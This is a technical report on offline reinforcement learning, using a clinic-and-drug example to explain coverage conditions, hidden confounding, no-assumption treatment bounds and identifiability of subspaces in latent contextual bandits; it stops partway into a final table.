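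Pushforward concentrability restricts how the illness progresses as well as what the log contains. If treatments have deterministic effects, then every state that can follow another must make up at least 1/C_S of the log, so there can be at most C_S such states. A large state space can satisfy the condition only if transitions are very random. Xie and Jiang show that the condition can hold when every transition distribution is a mixture of the same few distributions. Jia and colleagues prove that even with this coverage and linked trajectories, policy evaluation remains intractable in the worst case without a class F known to contain the right value function.

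Another option is to model the density ratio w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) as well as the value. The director tests f by checking whether the average of w · (f(s, a) − r − max f(s′)) is zero for every w in a second class. This test has no squared term, so the randomness averages out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses such ratios to find good policies with polynomially many records when the log covers only one good policy. The difficulty is then the size of the second class. In the drug example, the ratio for "give B" is zero on profiles that B never produces, so a class that contains this ratio for every possible division is again enormous.

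### Partial coverage

When the log covers only an optimal policy, uniform concentrability fails. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^*$-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that completeness and pessimism do not make up for this. Even when F contains Q* and is Bellman complete, and the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy is a small constant, the number of records needed can be arbitrarily large.

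Suppose each patient first receives drug u or drug v. One drug gives a slightly better chance of early improvement (1/2 + Δ rather than 1/2), which earns 1 point. The better drug leads to a mild condition and the other to a severe one, but at the second visit the director sees only a blood profile, one of many possible. At the third visit the director can see the condition, and there are three treatments, x, y and z. Treatment z earns 1 point in the mild condition and nothing in the severe one. In the severe condition, one of x and y earns 1 point and the other loses 2. The doctors chose between u and v by coin toss and always gave z at the third visit.

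The best policy starts with the better drug and finishes with z. The log's coverage coefficient for this policy is 2. Both conditions are worth 1 point under the best treatment, so Q* equals 1 for every blood profile. A class of four functions contains Q* and is complete.

The director can't risk x or y, because nobody in the log received either and one of them is harmful. She has to finish with z, so she must know which drug leads to the mild condition. She can learn this from early improvement, which takes about 1/Δ² patients (10,000 if Δ = 0.01), or by finding the same blood profile in a first-visit and a second-visit record, which takes about √S records. With too few records for either method, she can only guess, and she loses about half a point out of 1.5 on average. For a loss of at most ε, the lower bound on the sample size is of order (1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²). In longer versions of the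 example, the problem remains even if the records are linked, and the bound gains 2^H as a third term inside the minimum and a polynomial in H in the denominator.

In simpler problems, choosing the worse of two actions whose values differ by Δ reduces value by only Δ. Here the values of u and v are nearly equal only if the director treats the severe condition correctly, which she cannot do.

The example does not contradict two earlier positive results that Liu and colleagues review, because both results assume more. Xie and co-authors showed in 2021 that completeness and coverage of one policy are enough if F contains the value of every policy. F does not do so in the example, because under "always finish with z" a profile is worth 1 or 0 depending on the condition it leads to. Golowich and Moitra showed in 2024 that Q*-realizability and completeness are enough under partial coverage if F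 is linear.

For general classes, Liu and colleagues bound the loss by the sum of an estimation error and a decision complexity. The estimation error is the Bellman error that the remaining candidates for Q* can still have along the optimal policy's path. The decision complexity measures how much loss any policy must risk while several candidates remain. It is the smallest worst-case loss that a policy, or a random mixture of policies, can achieve over all models whose optimal values are still plausible. Before taking the worst case, they reduce the loss for models that fit the remaining candidates badly along their own best paths.

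Either completeness or a class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio keeps the estimation error small. So does a low-rank structure in the Bellman errors, if the log contains independent pairs of records from the same randomly drawn policy. Completeness did this in the example, but nothing there limited the decision complexity. Three conditions can do so:

- The best action beats the second best by a fixed gap in every state.
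- With continuous actions, value falls off fast enough as the action moves away from the best one.
- The objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy.

Any of these works with any of the conditions on estimation, which gives nine combinations, seven of them new. With the penalty, the number of records needed grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work.

The framework also exposes a weakness in a common form of pessimism, which picks the candidate value function with the lowest optimum and then acts on it. Suppose two candidates remain for a single decision. One gives treatment x a score of 100 and y a score of 0, and the other gives x 49 and y 51. The second has the lower optimum, so the rule picks y, which loses 100 points if the first candidate is correct. Choosing the treatment with the better worst case would instead select x, whose lowest score is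 49 compared with 0 for y, and would lose at most 2 points.

Liu and colleagues have no matching lower bound to show that their decision complexity is the right measure, and solving their optimisation exactly is computationally hard.

### Which combinations work

In all of these results, the log records the full state and there is no hidden confounding. Even the division of blood profiles depends only on the recorded profile, and a learner who saw each profile often enough would discover it. Except in Amortila's two-state example, the learner could find the answer with unlimited data, so the failures concern how much data it needs.

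In the table, "yes" means that a polynomial number of records is enough whatever the number of states.

| Coverage of the log | Assumption about values | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Every policy's value is linear | No, (d/2)^H records (Wang, Foster and Kakade) |
| Features | Linear and complete for the evaluated policy | Yes, for evaluation |
| All policies, unlinked records | F contains every policy's value | No, at least S^(1/3) records (Foster and colleagues) |
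| All policies, unlinked records | F contains Q* and is complete | Yes (Chen and Jiang) |
| All policies, linked trajectories | F contains the evaluated policy's value | No, for evaluation; exponential in H (Jia and colleagues) |
| All policies, linked trajectories | Every policy's value is linear | Yes, for finding a good policy (Tkachuk and Weisz) |
| Pushforward | F contains Q* | Yes (Xie and Jiang) |
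| One optimal policy | F contains Q* and is complete | No (Liu and colleagues) |
| One optimal policy | F contains Q* and is complete, and the best action leads by a fixed gap | Yes (Liu and colleagues) |
| One good policy | F contains every policy's value and is complete | Yes (Xie and co-authors, 2021) |
| One good policy | Classes contain the value and the density ratio, with a penalty in the objective | Yes (Zhan and colleagues) |

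## Hidden confounding in a log that covers every action

Nearly all the failures in the previous section came from too little data, but hidden confounding can make the director fail even with unlimited data, one visit and two actions. It occurs when an unrecorded variable u influences both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's recovery.

Hidden confounding separates two averages that would otherwise agree. One is m(a), the mean reward among the patients who received action a. The other is r̄(a), the mean reward if every patient received a. (The formulas leave out the context x, but the same reasoning applies within each context.) If r̄(a, u) is the mean reward on a of patients with hidden value u, then

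m(a) = Σ_u P(u | a) r̄(a, u)  and  r̄(a) = Σ_u P(u) r̄(a, u).

The first formula weights each kind of patient by its share of the patients who received a, and the second by its share of all patients. Many authors write the two averages as E[r | a] and E[r | do(a)], where "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of u.

Hidden confounding can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which doctors prescribe a new drug mostly to patients with access to good healthcare, which makes the drug appear more effective than it is. Liao and colleagues mention doctors who withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. If the records omit the move to comfort care, a learned policy may copy the withdrawal for patients who could have recovered.

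### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose the clinic has one drug, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Half the patients are severe cases. The doctors can see this, but the clerk's form has no box for it. They give the drug to 90 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones. Out of 2,000 patients, we would expect these numbers:

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Recovered | Recovery rate |
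|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 900 | 450 | 0.50 |
| Severe | No drug | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Mild | No drug | 900 | 810 | 0.90 |
| All | Drug | 1,000 | 545 | 0.545 |
| All | No drug | 1,000 | 830 | 0.83 |

The drug helps both groups. The recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725 if everyone received it and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55 if nobody did. But the director has only the last two rows, where patients on the drug do much worse because nine in ten of them were severe cases. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

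Under the doctors' current practice, 68.75 per cent of patients recover. If the director trusts the log and withdraws the drug, she will expect the recovery rate to rise to 83 per cent, but it will fall to 55 per cent.

She would not detect the confounding with any of the coverage checks. Each action has a logged probability of one half, so positivity holds by a wide margin and no policy has a concentrability coefficient above 2. For the guideline "give everyone the drug", the average weight is exactly 1 and the effective sample size is 1,000. Even within each hidden group, at least one patient in ten received each option.

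Pessimism doesn't help either. With δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding penalty from the section on single-policy coverage is 0.047 for each action. The resulting intervals are about 0.50 to 0.59 with the drug and 0.78 to 0.88 without it, and neither contains the true value. With 200,000 patients, the intervals would be a tenth as wide but still centered on the same wrong estimates.

By Bayes' rule, P(u | a) = P(u) π_b(a | u)/π_b(a). Substituting this into the formula for m(a) gives the size of the error:

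m(a) − r̄(a) = Cov_u(π_b(a | u), r̄(a, u)) / π_b(a).

The covariance, taken over the hidden kinds of patient, is −0.09 for the drug and +0.14 for no drug, so the errors are −0.18 and +0.28. There is no error if the doctors' choice does not depend on u, or if u does not affect recovery on a.

Coverage appears in this formula only as the denominator. Suppose the doctors had given the drug to 60 per cent of severe cases and 40 per cent of mild ones. The recorded recovery rates would then be 0.68 with the drug and 0.62 without it, which correctly ranks the drug higher. The ranking reverses once the doctors give the drug to more than about 65 per cent of severe cases and less than 35 per cent of mild ones. The overall probability of each action is one half in all these scenarios, so the director could not tell them apart by measuring coverage.

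### Why reweighting does not remove the bias

Inverse-probability weighting gives every patient on the drug a weight of 2 and returns 0.545 for "give everyone the drug". The report's earlier derivation of this method replaced m(x, a) with r̄(x, a), a step that is no longer valid. A doubly robust estimator also returns 0.545, because both of its models use only recorded variables.

Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2024) work out the correct weights in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*. If the director knew u, she would weight each patient by 1/π_b(a | x, u), which is 1/0.9 for a severe case on the drug and 10 for a mild one. Without u, she could still get the right answer by averaging these weights over patients with the same context, action and reward. In the clinic, the average is (450/0.9 + 95/0.1)/545, or about 2.66, for patients on the drug who recovered, and (450/0.9 +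 5/0.1)/455, or about 1.21, for those who did not.

The correct weights therefore depend on the outcome, because a patient who recovered on the drug is more likely to have been a mild case than one who did not, and mild cases are under-represented among those who received it. To calculate the weights, the director would need to know how many of the 545 recovered patients were mild cases, which nobody recorded.

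The director can't test for the problem using the log alone. The distribution of records would be exactly the same if doctors still treated severe cases more often but severity had no effect on recovery, and every patient had a 0.545 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.83 chance without it. In that case, the drug really would be harmful. The director may find this explanation medically absurd, but she can't rule it out by collecting more records of the same kind.

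The same construction works for any log of single visits, so such a log is always consistent with there being no hidden confounding. To assume there is none, Bareinboim and colleagues require that the new policy have access to every recorded variable that influenced the logged action, and that whatever else influenced the action be independent of the unrecorded influences on all other variables. They call this two-part condition opaque and untestable in practice, but randomising the treatment guarantees that it holds.

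Bareinboim and colleagues also show that a confounded log can slow a learner that later experiments. One arm of their bandit has a true success rate of 40 per cent but a logged rate of zero, and the other has a true rate of 30 per cent but a logged rate of 37.5 per cent. They gave a standard trial-and-error algorithm 5,000 of these records before it began experimenting. It took all 10,000 further rounds to fully lose its bias towards the worse arm, while the same algorithm without the records soon found the better one.

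### Bounds that need no assumption about u

The director can still draw some conclusions without knowing anything about u. The mean reward if everyone received a is

r̄(a) = π_b(a) · m(a) + [1 − π_b(a)] · (mean reward on a of the patients who received something else).

The log determines everything on the right-hand side except the last mean, which concerns outcomes that never happened. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does this mean, and therefore

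π_b(a) · m(a) ≤ r̄(a) ≤ π_b(a) · m(a) + 1 − π_b(a).

These are the no-assumption bounds from Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). To compute them, the director fills in the missing outcome of each patient who did not receive a, first with 0 and then with 1, and averages over all patients each time. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out that this works even if no two patients share a context.

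| Guideline | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 545/2,000 = 0.2725 | 1,545/2,000 = 0.7725 | 0.725 |
| Drug for nobody | 830/2,000 = 0.415 | 1,830/2,000 = 0.915 | 0.55 |

The width of each interval is 1 − π_b(a), which is one half here. More records reduce the sampling error in each endpoint, from about ±0.02 with 2,000 patients to about ±0.002 with 200,000. But the interval stays 0.5 wide, because half of all future patients will also go without the drug, and nobody will see how they would have done on it. However many records there are, they are consistent with the doctors having withheld the drug from exactly the patients it could not help, or from exactly those it would have cured.

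An earlier section gave similar bounds for pairs missing from the log, in which only actions with a logged probability of zero added to the width. When hidden confounding is possible, every patient whose doctor departed from the guideline adds to it. For a guideline π, the width is

1 − Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a | x) π_b(a | x),

which is the probability that the guideline and the doctor choose different treatments for the same patient. The bounds determine the value only if the doctors follow the guideline every time.

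Recording more about each patient doesn't narrow the bounds for "give everyone the drug". *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a study of hospital mortality, calculates the bounds separately for each set of patient characteristics. The width for a context x is 1 − π_b(a | x), and these widths average 1 − π_b(a) over all patients, as before. More detailed records help only if the director is willing to assume they reduce confounding.

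The bounds also can't show that one treatment beats another for everyone. For two actions a and b, the lower bound for a is at most π_b(a). The upper bound for b is at least 1 − π_b(b), which is never less than π_b(a), so the two intervals always overlap. In the clinic, the effect of the drug on the recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.2725 − 0.915 = −0.6425 to 0.7725 − 0.415 = 0.3575. This range is half as wide as the range from −1 to 1 that is possible without data, but it includes zero because the intervals overlap.

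The bounds can still rule out a specific claim. Suppose the manufacturer predicts that 80 per cent of the clinic's patients would recover if all took the drug. The director can reject this prediction because the upper bound is 77.25 per cent. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) uses bounds of this type to test simulators of real processes, and extends them to sequences of actions. The bounds remain valid under any amount of hidden confounding.

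For a fixed sequence of treatments, the width of Manski's bounds, as a share of the range of total reward, is the probability that the doctors depart from the sequence at some point. If the doctors decide by coin toss at each of twenty visits, the bounds exclude only about a millionth of the range. If they follow the sequence with 95 per cent probability at each visit, the width is 0.64. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that many people regard these bounds as uninformative in practice, and narrows them by considering only cases in which the patient's condition stays within a chosen range throughout.

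### A linear model with unrecorded features

In earlier sections, the director could use a linear model to learn about patients who did not appear in the log. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, ask what such a model can do when the log leaves out some of its features. In their setting, a context has d features and the log records only the first L. Writing x^o for the recorded features and x^h for the hidden ones, the reward of action a is

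r = w_a^o · x^o + w_a^h · x^h + noise.

They prove that no behaviour policy makes the weights identifiable. For any set of weights, there is a different set that gives the same distribution of recorded features, actions and rewards when each set is paired with a suitable distribution of hidden features.

The only weights the proof changes are the hidden ones. Suppose there is one hidden feature, with weight w₁ under the first account and w₂ under the second. For half the patients, the feature equals 1/w₁ under the first account and 1/w₂ under the second. For the rest, it equals 0 under both. Under either account, the feature adds 1 to the reward of half the patients and nothing to the reward of the others.

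The difference between these two accounts matters little to the director, because it amounts to measuring frailty in different units. Any guideline that uses only recorded features has the same value under both. The weights matter more if she will see future patients' hidden features and wants to base treatment on them, which is the situation Tennenholtz and colleagues consider. In one of their examples, privacy rules have removed patients' socioeconomic details from a chemotherapy dataset, but doctors will know these details when they treat the next patient.

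Another of their results shows what happens when the doctors act on the hidden features. Suppose the director fits a linear regression to the patients who received a, using only the recorded features. With unlimited data, her coefficients converge to

w_a^o + R₁₁(a)⁻¹ R₁₂(a) w_a^h.

Here R₁₁(a) is the average of x^o(x^o)ᵀ among patients who received a, and R₁₂(a) is the average of x^o(x^h)ᵀ among the same patients. She can estimate R₁₁(a) from the log but not R₁₂(a), which depends on the hidden features and on how the doctors used them.

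We can check this in the clinic example, where the only recorded feature is the constant 1 and the hidden feature is 1 for severe cases and 0 for mild ones. For patients on the drug, w^o = 0.95, w^h = −0.45, R₁₁ = 1, and R₁₂ = 0.9, the share of those patients who are severe cases. The regression therefore returns 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.545, while the value of giving everyone the drug is 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725.

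The regression gives the director one equation for two unknown weights, and she doesn't know the coefficient 0.9 in it. The account in which severity has no effect satisfies the same equation with w^o = 0.545 and w^h = 0. That account is also linear and assumes the same doctors and mix of patients, so assuming linearity does not identify the value of even the simplest guideline. In general, she has L equations for the d weights of each action. Tennenholtz and colleagues use these equations to speed up learning from new patients whose features are all visible. A later section discusses this use of new data.

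### Two decision processes with the same log

With repeated visits, the error can accumulate. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs two decision processes that generate identical logs, but the same guideline has very different values in each. The rewards depend only on recorded states, so the director knows the reward for each state. The hidden variable affects only which state comes next.

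At each of H visits, a doctor either gives a patient the drug or does not, and the patient is then either well (reward 1) or unwell (reward 0). A hidden condition u, equal to 1 or 2, determines whether the drug works at that visit. The condition is drawn at each visit, independently of the past. The parameter ε lies between 0 and 1/2, and z₁ and z₂ can be any probabilities.

| | First process | Second process |
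|---|---|---|
| Probability that u = 1 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 + ε |
| Probability that u = 2 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε |
| Doctors give the drug when u = 1 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε |
| Doctors give the drug when u = 2 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 + ε |
| Well after the drug when u = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Well after the drug when u = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Well without the drug when u = 1 | z₁ | z₂ |
| Well without the drug when u = 2 | z₂ | z₁ |

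(Kausik and colleagues allow the drug to work with probability z when u = 1 and 1 − z when u = 2. The table uses z = 0, which gives the largest difference.)

To check that the logs agree, we calculate how often each combination of treatment and result occurs. A patient who receives the drug is well if u = 2 and unwell if u = 1. The probability that u = 2 and the doctor gives the drug is (1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε) in the first process and (1/2 − ε)(1/2 + ε) in the second. Both equal 1/4 − ε². The probability that u = 1 and the doctor gives the drug is also 1/4 − ε² in both processes.

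Without the drug, the probability of being well afterwards is

(1/2 − ε)² z₁ + (1/2 + ε)² z₂

in the first process. In the second, the same two terms appear in the opposite order. The doctors withhold the drug with probability 1/2 + 2ε² in both, so the probability of being unwell without the drug also agrees.

None of these probabilities depends on the patient's current state, and u is independent from one visit to the next. Whole trajectories therefore have the same distribution in both processes, and linking each patient's visits doesn't help. (A hidden variable that stays fixed for each patient is a different matter, which the next section takes up.)

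Suppose the guideline is to give the drug at every visit. The patient is well after a visit exactly when u = 2. The guideline's value is therefore H(1/2 + ε) in the first process and H(1/2 − ε) in the second, a difference of 2εH. Both processes produce the same data, so any method must return the same estimate for both, and its error is at least εH for one of them.

For ε = 0.1 and twenty visits, the two values are 12 and 8. The doctors give the drug at 48 per cent of visits, so the log covers both treatments almost equally. Patients are well after half of those visits, and the usual calculation puts the guideline's value at 10, which is wrong in both processes.

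In Rawat's terms, the director has used the observed transition probability P(s′ | s, a) in a recursion that requires P(s′ | s, do(a)). *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) concludes that conventional methods of learning a model from such logs are inconsistent, meaning they do not converge to the right model even with unlimited data.

The director also can't tell from the log whether giving the drug is the better choice. If z₁ = z₂ = 1/2, withholding the drug is worth 10 in both processes, while giving it is worth 2 points more in the first and 2 points less in the second. Even if she chooses at random, she loses at least 1 point on average, compared with the better choice, in one of the two processes.

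The gap can be almost as large as the whole range of values. Kausik and colleagues set ε = 1/2 − 1/H². With twenty visits, the guideline is then worth 19.95 in one process and 0.05 in the other. The doctors give the drug at about one visit in 200, so this extreme case combines strong confounding with weak coverage. But the gap still grows in proportion to H when ε is small, even though both treatments are then common and the doctors' choices depend only slightly on u. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits that dependence and so bounds the gap, but no estimator is consistent for any Γ above 1.

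*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) tests current algorithms on a related problem with a simulated one-legged robot. The controller that generated the log received all eleven measurements of the robot's state, but the learner did not receive the angle of the thigh joint. Standard methods performed poorly despite using powerful deep learning models. Some of the poor performance may come from controlling the robot without that angle, which would be harder even with an unconfounded log.

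A hidden variable that persists from visit to visit can mislead the director even if the doctors ignore it. Kausik and colleagues construct an example in which the doctors' choices depend only on the recorded state, and the guideline is at most twice as likely as the doctors to choose any action. The guideline's value grows in proportion to H, but working backwards visit by visit gives an estimate that grows no faster than log H, even with unlimited data, because the recorded state omits past information that helps predict the future. Weighting each patient's whole course of treatment would still be correct on average, since nothing hidden affects the doctors' choices, but the weights can be as large as 2^H.

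## Two different latent bandits that produce the same log

If the clinic's doctors had chosen every treatment by coin toss, there would be no hidden confounding and the director could trust the log's averages. But an adaptive guideline also depends on how a patient's response to one treatment predicts their response to another. If the director can estimate this from the log, a doctor can use it to learn more quickly how a new patient responds.

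Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2025), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Contextual Bandits*, the published version of their work on latent bandits, study when and how a log can help in this way. In their model, the linear latent contextual bandit, a known vector φ(x, a) of d_A features describes each context and action. Every patient has a reward parameter β, also a vector of d_A numbers, and treatment a in context x gives that patient the reward

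r = φ(x, a) · β + noise.

The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the actions. As in other latent bandits, β is fixed for each patient and is not recorded in the log.

The model also assumes that patients differ in only a few underlying ways. It sets β = Uθ, where the latent parameter θ has d_K entries, far fewer than d_A, and the matrix U is the same for everyone. Every patient's β therefore lies in the same subspace of dimension d_K. If d_K = 1, the subspace is a line through the origin, and patients differ only in where their β lies on that line.

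Nobody knows U or the subspace in advance. Even unlimited data cannot determine U exactly, because doubling U and halving every θ leaves all rewards unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice of units for frailty in the previous section. The subspace stays the same under such changes, so the director needs to learn the subspace rather than U.

### How the subspace helps with a new patient

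Suppose there are two features, and β consists of a patient's responses to a drug early and late in the illness. A doctor who knows nothing about the subspace has to learn these two numbers separately. If she knows that they are always equal, she can learn both from one early visit, apart from noise. With more features, the reduction is larger, from d_A suitably different observations to d_K.

The usual measure of how fast a learner adapts is regret, the total reward it loses over T decisions compared with someone who knows β from the start. A standard algorithm called LinUCB keeps a set of values of β that fit the patient's results so far, and picks the action that would earn the most under the most favourable β in the set. Its regret grows as d_A√T. Kausik and colleagues shrink the set by also requiring β to lie close to a subspace estimated from N logged trajectories. Leaving out logarithms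 and some constants that reflect the quality of the log, their regret is at most of order

min( d_A√T,  d_K√T · (1 + √(d_A T/(d_K N))) ).

One simulation has 50 features, a two-dimensional subspace and 5,000 logged trajectories. For T = 200 decisions about a new patient, the formula gives 707 without the log and 57 with it. The advantage shrinks as T grows, because small errors in the estimated subspace add up. The 2025 paper proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

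The earlier *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) assumed that the learner knows more. It used a finite number of patient or user types with a known reward distribution for each, so the learner only had to identify the type. Kausik and colleagues compared the two approaches on film recommendations, using a model with 200 features and an 18-dimensional subspace fitted to real ratings. Methods that sorted users into 18 fixed types did slightly better at first, but most users do not match any type exactly, and their losses typically kept growing at a steady rate. The practical version of the subspace method did at least as well as LinUCB throughout.

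Kausik and colleagues generated their logs by recommending 50 films, chosen uniformly at random, to each simulated user. This comparison therefore shows how much a good log helps, but it does not test whether ordinary logs are good enough.

### Three ways to lose the subspace

Kausik and colleagues also prove that some logs do not determine the subspace at all. Their lemma covers three situations:

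- The contexts in a trajectory depend on each other, but neither the contexts nor the behaviour policy π_b depends on θ.
- The contexts depend on θ, but π_b does not.
- π_b depends on θ, but the contexts do not, and they are independent of each other.

For each situation, the lemma gives two linear latent contextual bandits that produce logs with exactly the same distribution under the same behaviour policy. Every context-action pair has a probability of at least 1/4 in these logs, but the two subspaces are orthogonal, so a patient's position in one gives no information about a position in the other. The lemma holds even with infinitely many trajectories of infinite length.

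The situation with dependent contexts is the most surprising, since nothing hidden affects either the treatments or the contexts.

### A drug that may reverse its effect

Suppose the illness has an early stage x and a late stage y. In both stages, the doctors give either a single dose (action 0) or a double dose (action 1) of the same drug, and the reward is the change in the patient's condition. The features are

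φ(x, 0) = (1, 0), φ(x, 1) = (2, 0), φ(y, 0) = (0, 1), φ(y, 1) = (0, 2).

The two entries of β are the patient's response per dose in the early and late stages of the illness. In the same-sign bandit, β is (1, 1) for half the patients and (−1, −1) for the others, so if the drug helps a patient early, it also helps late. In the opposite-sign bandit, β is (1, −1) for half the patients and (−1, 1) for the others, so the drug's effect reverses as the illness progresses.

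The clinic follows each patient for a limited time, and nobody changes stage during that time. Half the patients are in the early stage and half are in the late stage, regardless of β. At each visit, the doctor tosses a coin to choose the dose.

| | Same-sign bandit | Opposite-sign bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Values of β, each for half the patients | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| Early-stage patients in the log | Half gain 1 per dose, half lose 1 | Half gain 1 per dose, half lose 1 |
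| Late-stage patients in the log | Half gain 1 per dose, half lose 1 | Half gain 1 per dose, half lose 1 |
| Best late dose if the drug helped early | Double | Single |
| Best late dose if the drug harmed early | Single | Double |

The two bandits produce the same distribution of whole trajectories for any number of visits H. A patient is in the early stage with probability 1/2, and each sequence of doses has probability (1/2)^H. Given the stage and the doses, the rewards depend on only one entry of β, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability in both bandits. Each of the four context-action pairs has probability 1/4 in the log, both overall and within each group of patients who share the same β.

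A new patient comes to the clinic in the early stage, clearly benefits from the drug, and later moves to the late stage. In that stage, a double dose earns 2 and a single dose earns 1 in the same-sign bandit, compared with −2 and −1 in the opposite-sign bandit. In either bandit, the wrong dose earns 1 point less per visit than the right one, and the log does not show which dose is wrong.

The director can still learn the value of any guideline that ignores a patient's earlier results, because both bandits have an average reward of zero for every pair and the log shows these averages correctly. But she can't learn from the log the value of a late-stage guideline that depends on those results, such as "give a double dose to patients whom the drug helped early, and a single dose to the others". This guideline averages 0.5 points per late visit in the same-sign bandit and −0.5 in the opposite-sign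 bandit.

The coverage checks from earlier sections would all pass. The doses are random, the largest weight for any fixed guideline is 2, and there is no hidden confounding.

The example requires new patients to differ from the logged ones. If future patients also stay in a single stage throughout treatment, the same guidelines are best in both bandits, and the director loses nothing by not knowing which one she faces. The model of Kausik and colleagues specifies how contexts and actions produce rewards but not how contexts arise, so it allows both kinds of future patient. A clinic that uses short studies to plan long courses of treatment would see patients who change stages, and the best guidelines for them depend on which bandit is the true one.

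Assuming the wrong subspace can be worse than assuming none. Suppose the same-sign bandit is the true one, but the doctor's software uses the opposite-sign subspace and estimates the patient's position on that line by least squares. A patient with β = (1, 1) makes ten early visits on the double dose and gains 2 each time. The software then predicts that the drug will be harmful in the late stage and recommends single doses. Each late visit is evidence against this prediction, but a double dose has four times the weight of a single dose in the regression, so without noise the recommendation stays wrong for the first forty late visits. Software that estimated the two responses separately would recommend correctly after one late visit.

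The algorithms of Kausik and colleagues have a safeguard against relying on a poor subspace for too long. The practical algorithm stops using the subspace once the losses it might cause exceed those of learning without it. This works if the algorithm has a valid bound on the subspace's error, but a log that fits two orthogonal subspaces equally well cannot provide one.

### The missing correlation

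The two bandits differ only in the sign of the correlation between the early response, β₁, and the late response, β₂. In both bandits, β₁ and β₂ average zero, and their squares average 1. The average of β₁β₂ is +1 in the same-sign bandit and −1 in the opposite-sign bandit.

The log contains no information about the average of β₁β₂. When a patient receives a single dose at two early visits, the product of the two rewards averages β₁² over the patients, since the noise cancels out. Two late visits give the average of β₂². To estimate the average of β₁β₂, the director needs an early reward and a late reward from the same patient, and no logged patient has both.

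In Tian and colleagues' coin example, linking two flips of the same coin was enough to distinguish a bag of fair coins from a bag of trick coins. The clinic's records are also linked, and its trajectories can be as long as we like, but each trajectory repeats the same kind of measurement.

Data from a few patients seen in both stages would settle the question, but data from patients who stay in one stage would not help, however many there were. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and some patients receive a single dose once in each stage. The product of a patient's two rewards then has a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 3. With a dozen such patients, the average product has a standard error of 0.5, so its sign is very likely to be right.

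The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of stages. Suppose the illness had fifty stages, each logged patient stayed in one of them, and every response was 1 or −1 per dose. Each one-dimensional subspace is then a pattern of fifty signs, and reversing every sign gives the same subspace. That leaves 2⁴⁹ different subspaces, or about 560 trillion, that all produce the same log. A doctor who knew the pattern could infer a new patient's response in every stage from the response in one. Without it, she has to test the drug again at each new stage and will start with the wrong dose in about half of them.

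### When contexts or treatments depend on the latent parameter

Kausik and colleagues' 2024 proof uses the same two bandits for the other two situations in the lemma. These examples do not work as written, but small changes repair both.

When contexts depend on θ, the 2024 proof keeps the early and late stages and places each patient in the stage where the drug helps, which is the one whose features have a positive dot product with β. This rule gives each patient in the opposite-sign bandit a single stage, because the drug helps them in exactly one. In the same-sign bandit, the drug helps a patient with β = (1, 1) in both stages and a patient with β = (−1, −1) in neither, so the rule does not determine where these patients go. No choice of stages for them would make the logs match, because the drug would help every patient in the opposite-sign log but harm half the patients in the same-sign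 log.

We can fix this by letting the stage depend on how strongly a patient responds, but not on whether the response is good or bad. Let β be c(1, 1) in the same-sign bandit and c(1, −1) in the opposite-sign bandit, where c is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Patients with c = 1 or −1 are always in the early stage, and patients with c = 2 or −2 are always in the late stage. The doctors choose the dose by coin toss as before.

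In both bandits, half the logged patients are then in the early stage, with a response of 1 or −1 per dose, and half are in the late stage, with a response of 2 or −2. Both signs are equally likely in each stage. A patient's rewards depend only on that response and the doses, so the two bandits produce the same distribution of trajectories for any number of visits. Each context-action pair again has a probability of 1/4.

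When the behaviour policy depends on θ, the 2024 proof uses a single context and four actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At the clinic, these could mean raising drug A, raising drug B, lowering drug A and lowering drug B, relative to a standard prescription. In this example, the doctors know β and choose at random between the two changes that help the patient. Each action then makes up a quarter of the records in both bandits, and every reward is 1 plus noise, so a single record has the same distribution in both.

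Linked trajectories differ between the two bandits. In the same-sign bandit, the patients who benefit from more A also benefit from more B, so after two visits, doctors have raised A at one visit and B at the other for a quarter of the patients. This never happens in the opposite-sign bandit, where the patients who benefit from more A need less B. The director can therefore tell the bandits apart by checking which actions each patient received, without looking at the rewards.

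The same distribution of c fixes this example. For patients with c = 1 or c = −1, the doctors change only drug A, and for patients with c = 2 or c = −2, they change only drug B. At each visit, they toss a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the drug. In both bandits, the log then contains one group whose response to more A is 1 or −1 and another whose response to more B is 2 or −2, with both signs equally likely. Trajectories therefore match at any length, and each action still has a probability of 1/4.

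| Situation | What the 2024 example gets wrong | What differs in the repaired log |
|---|---|---|
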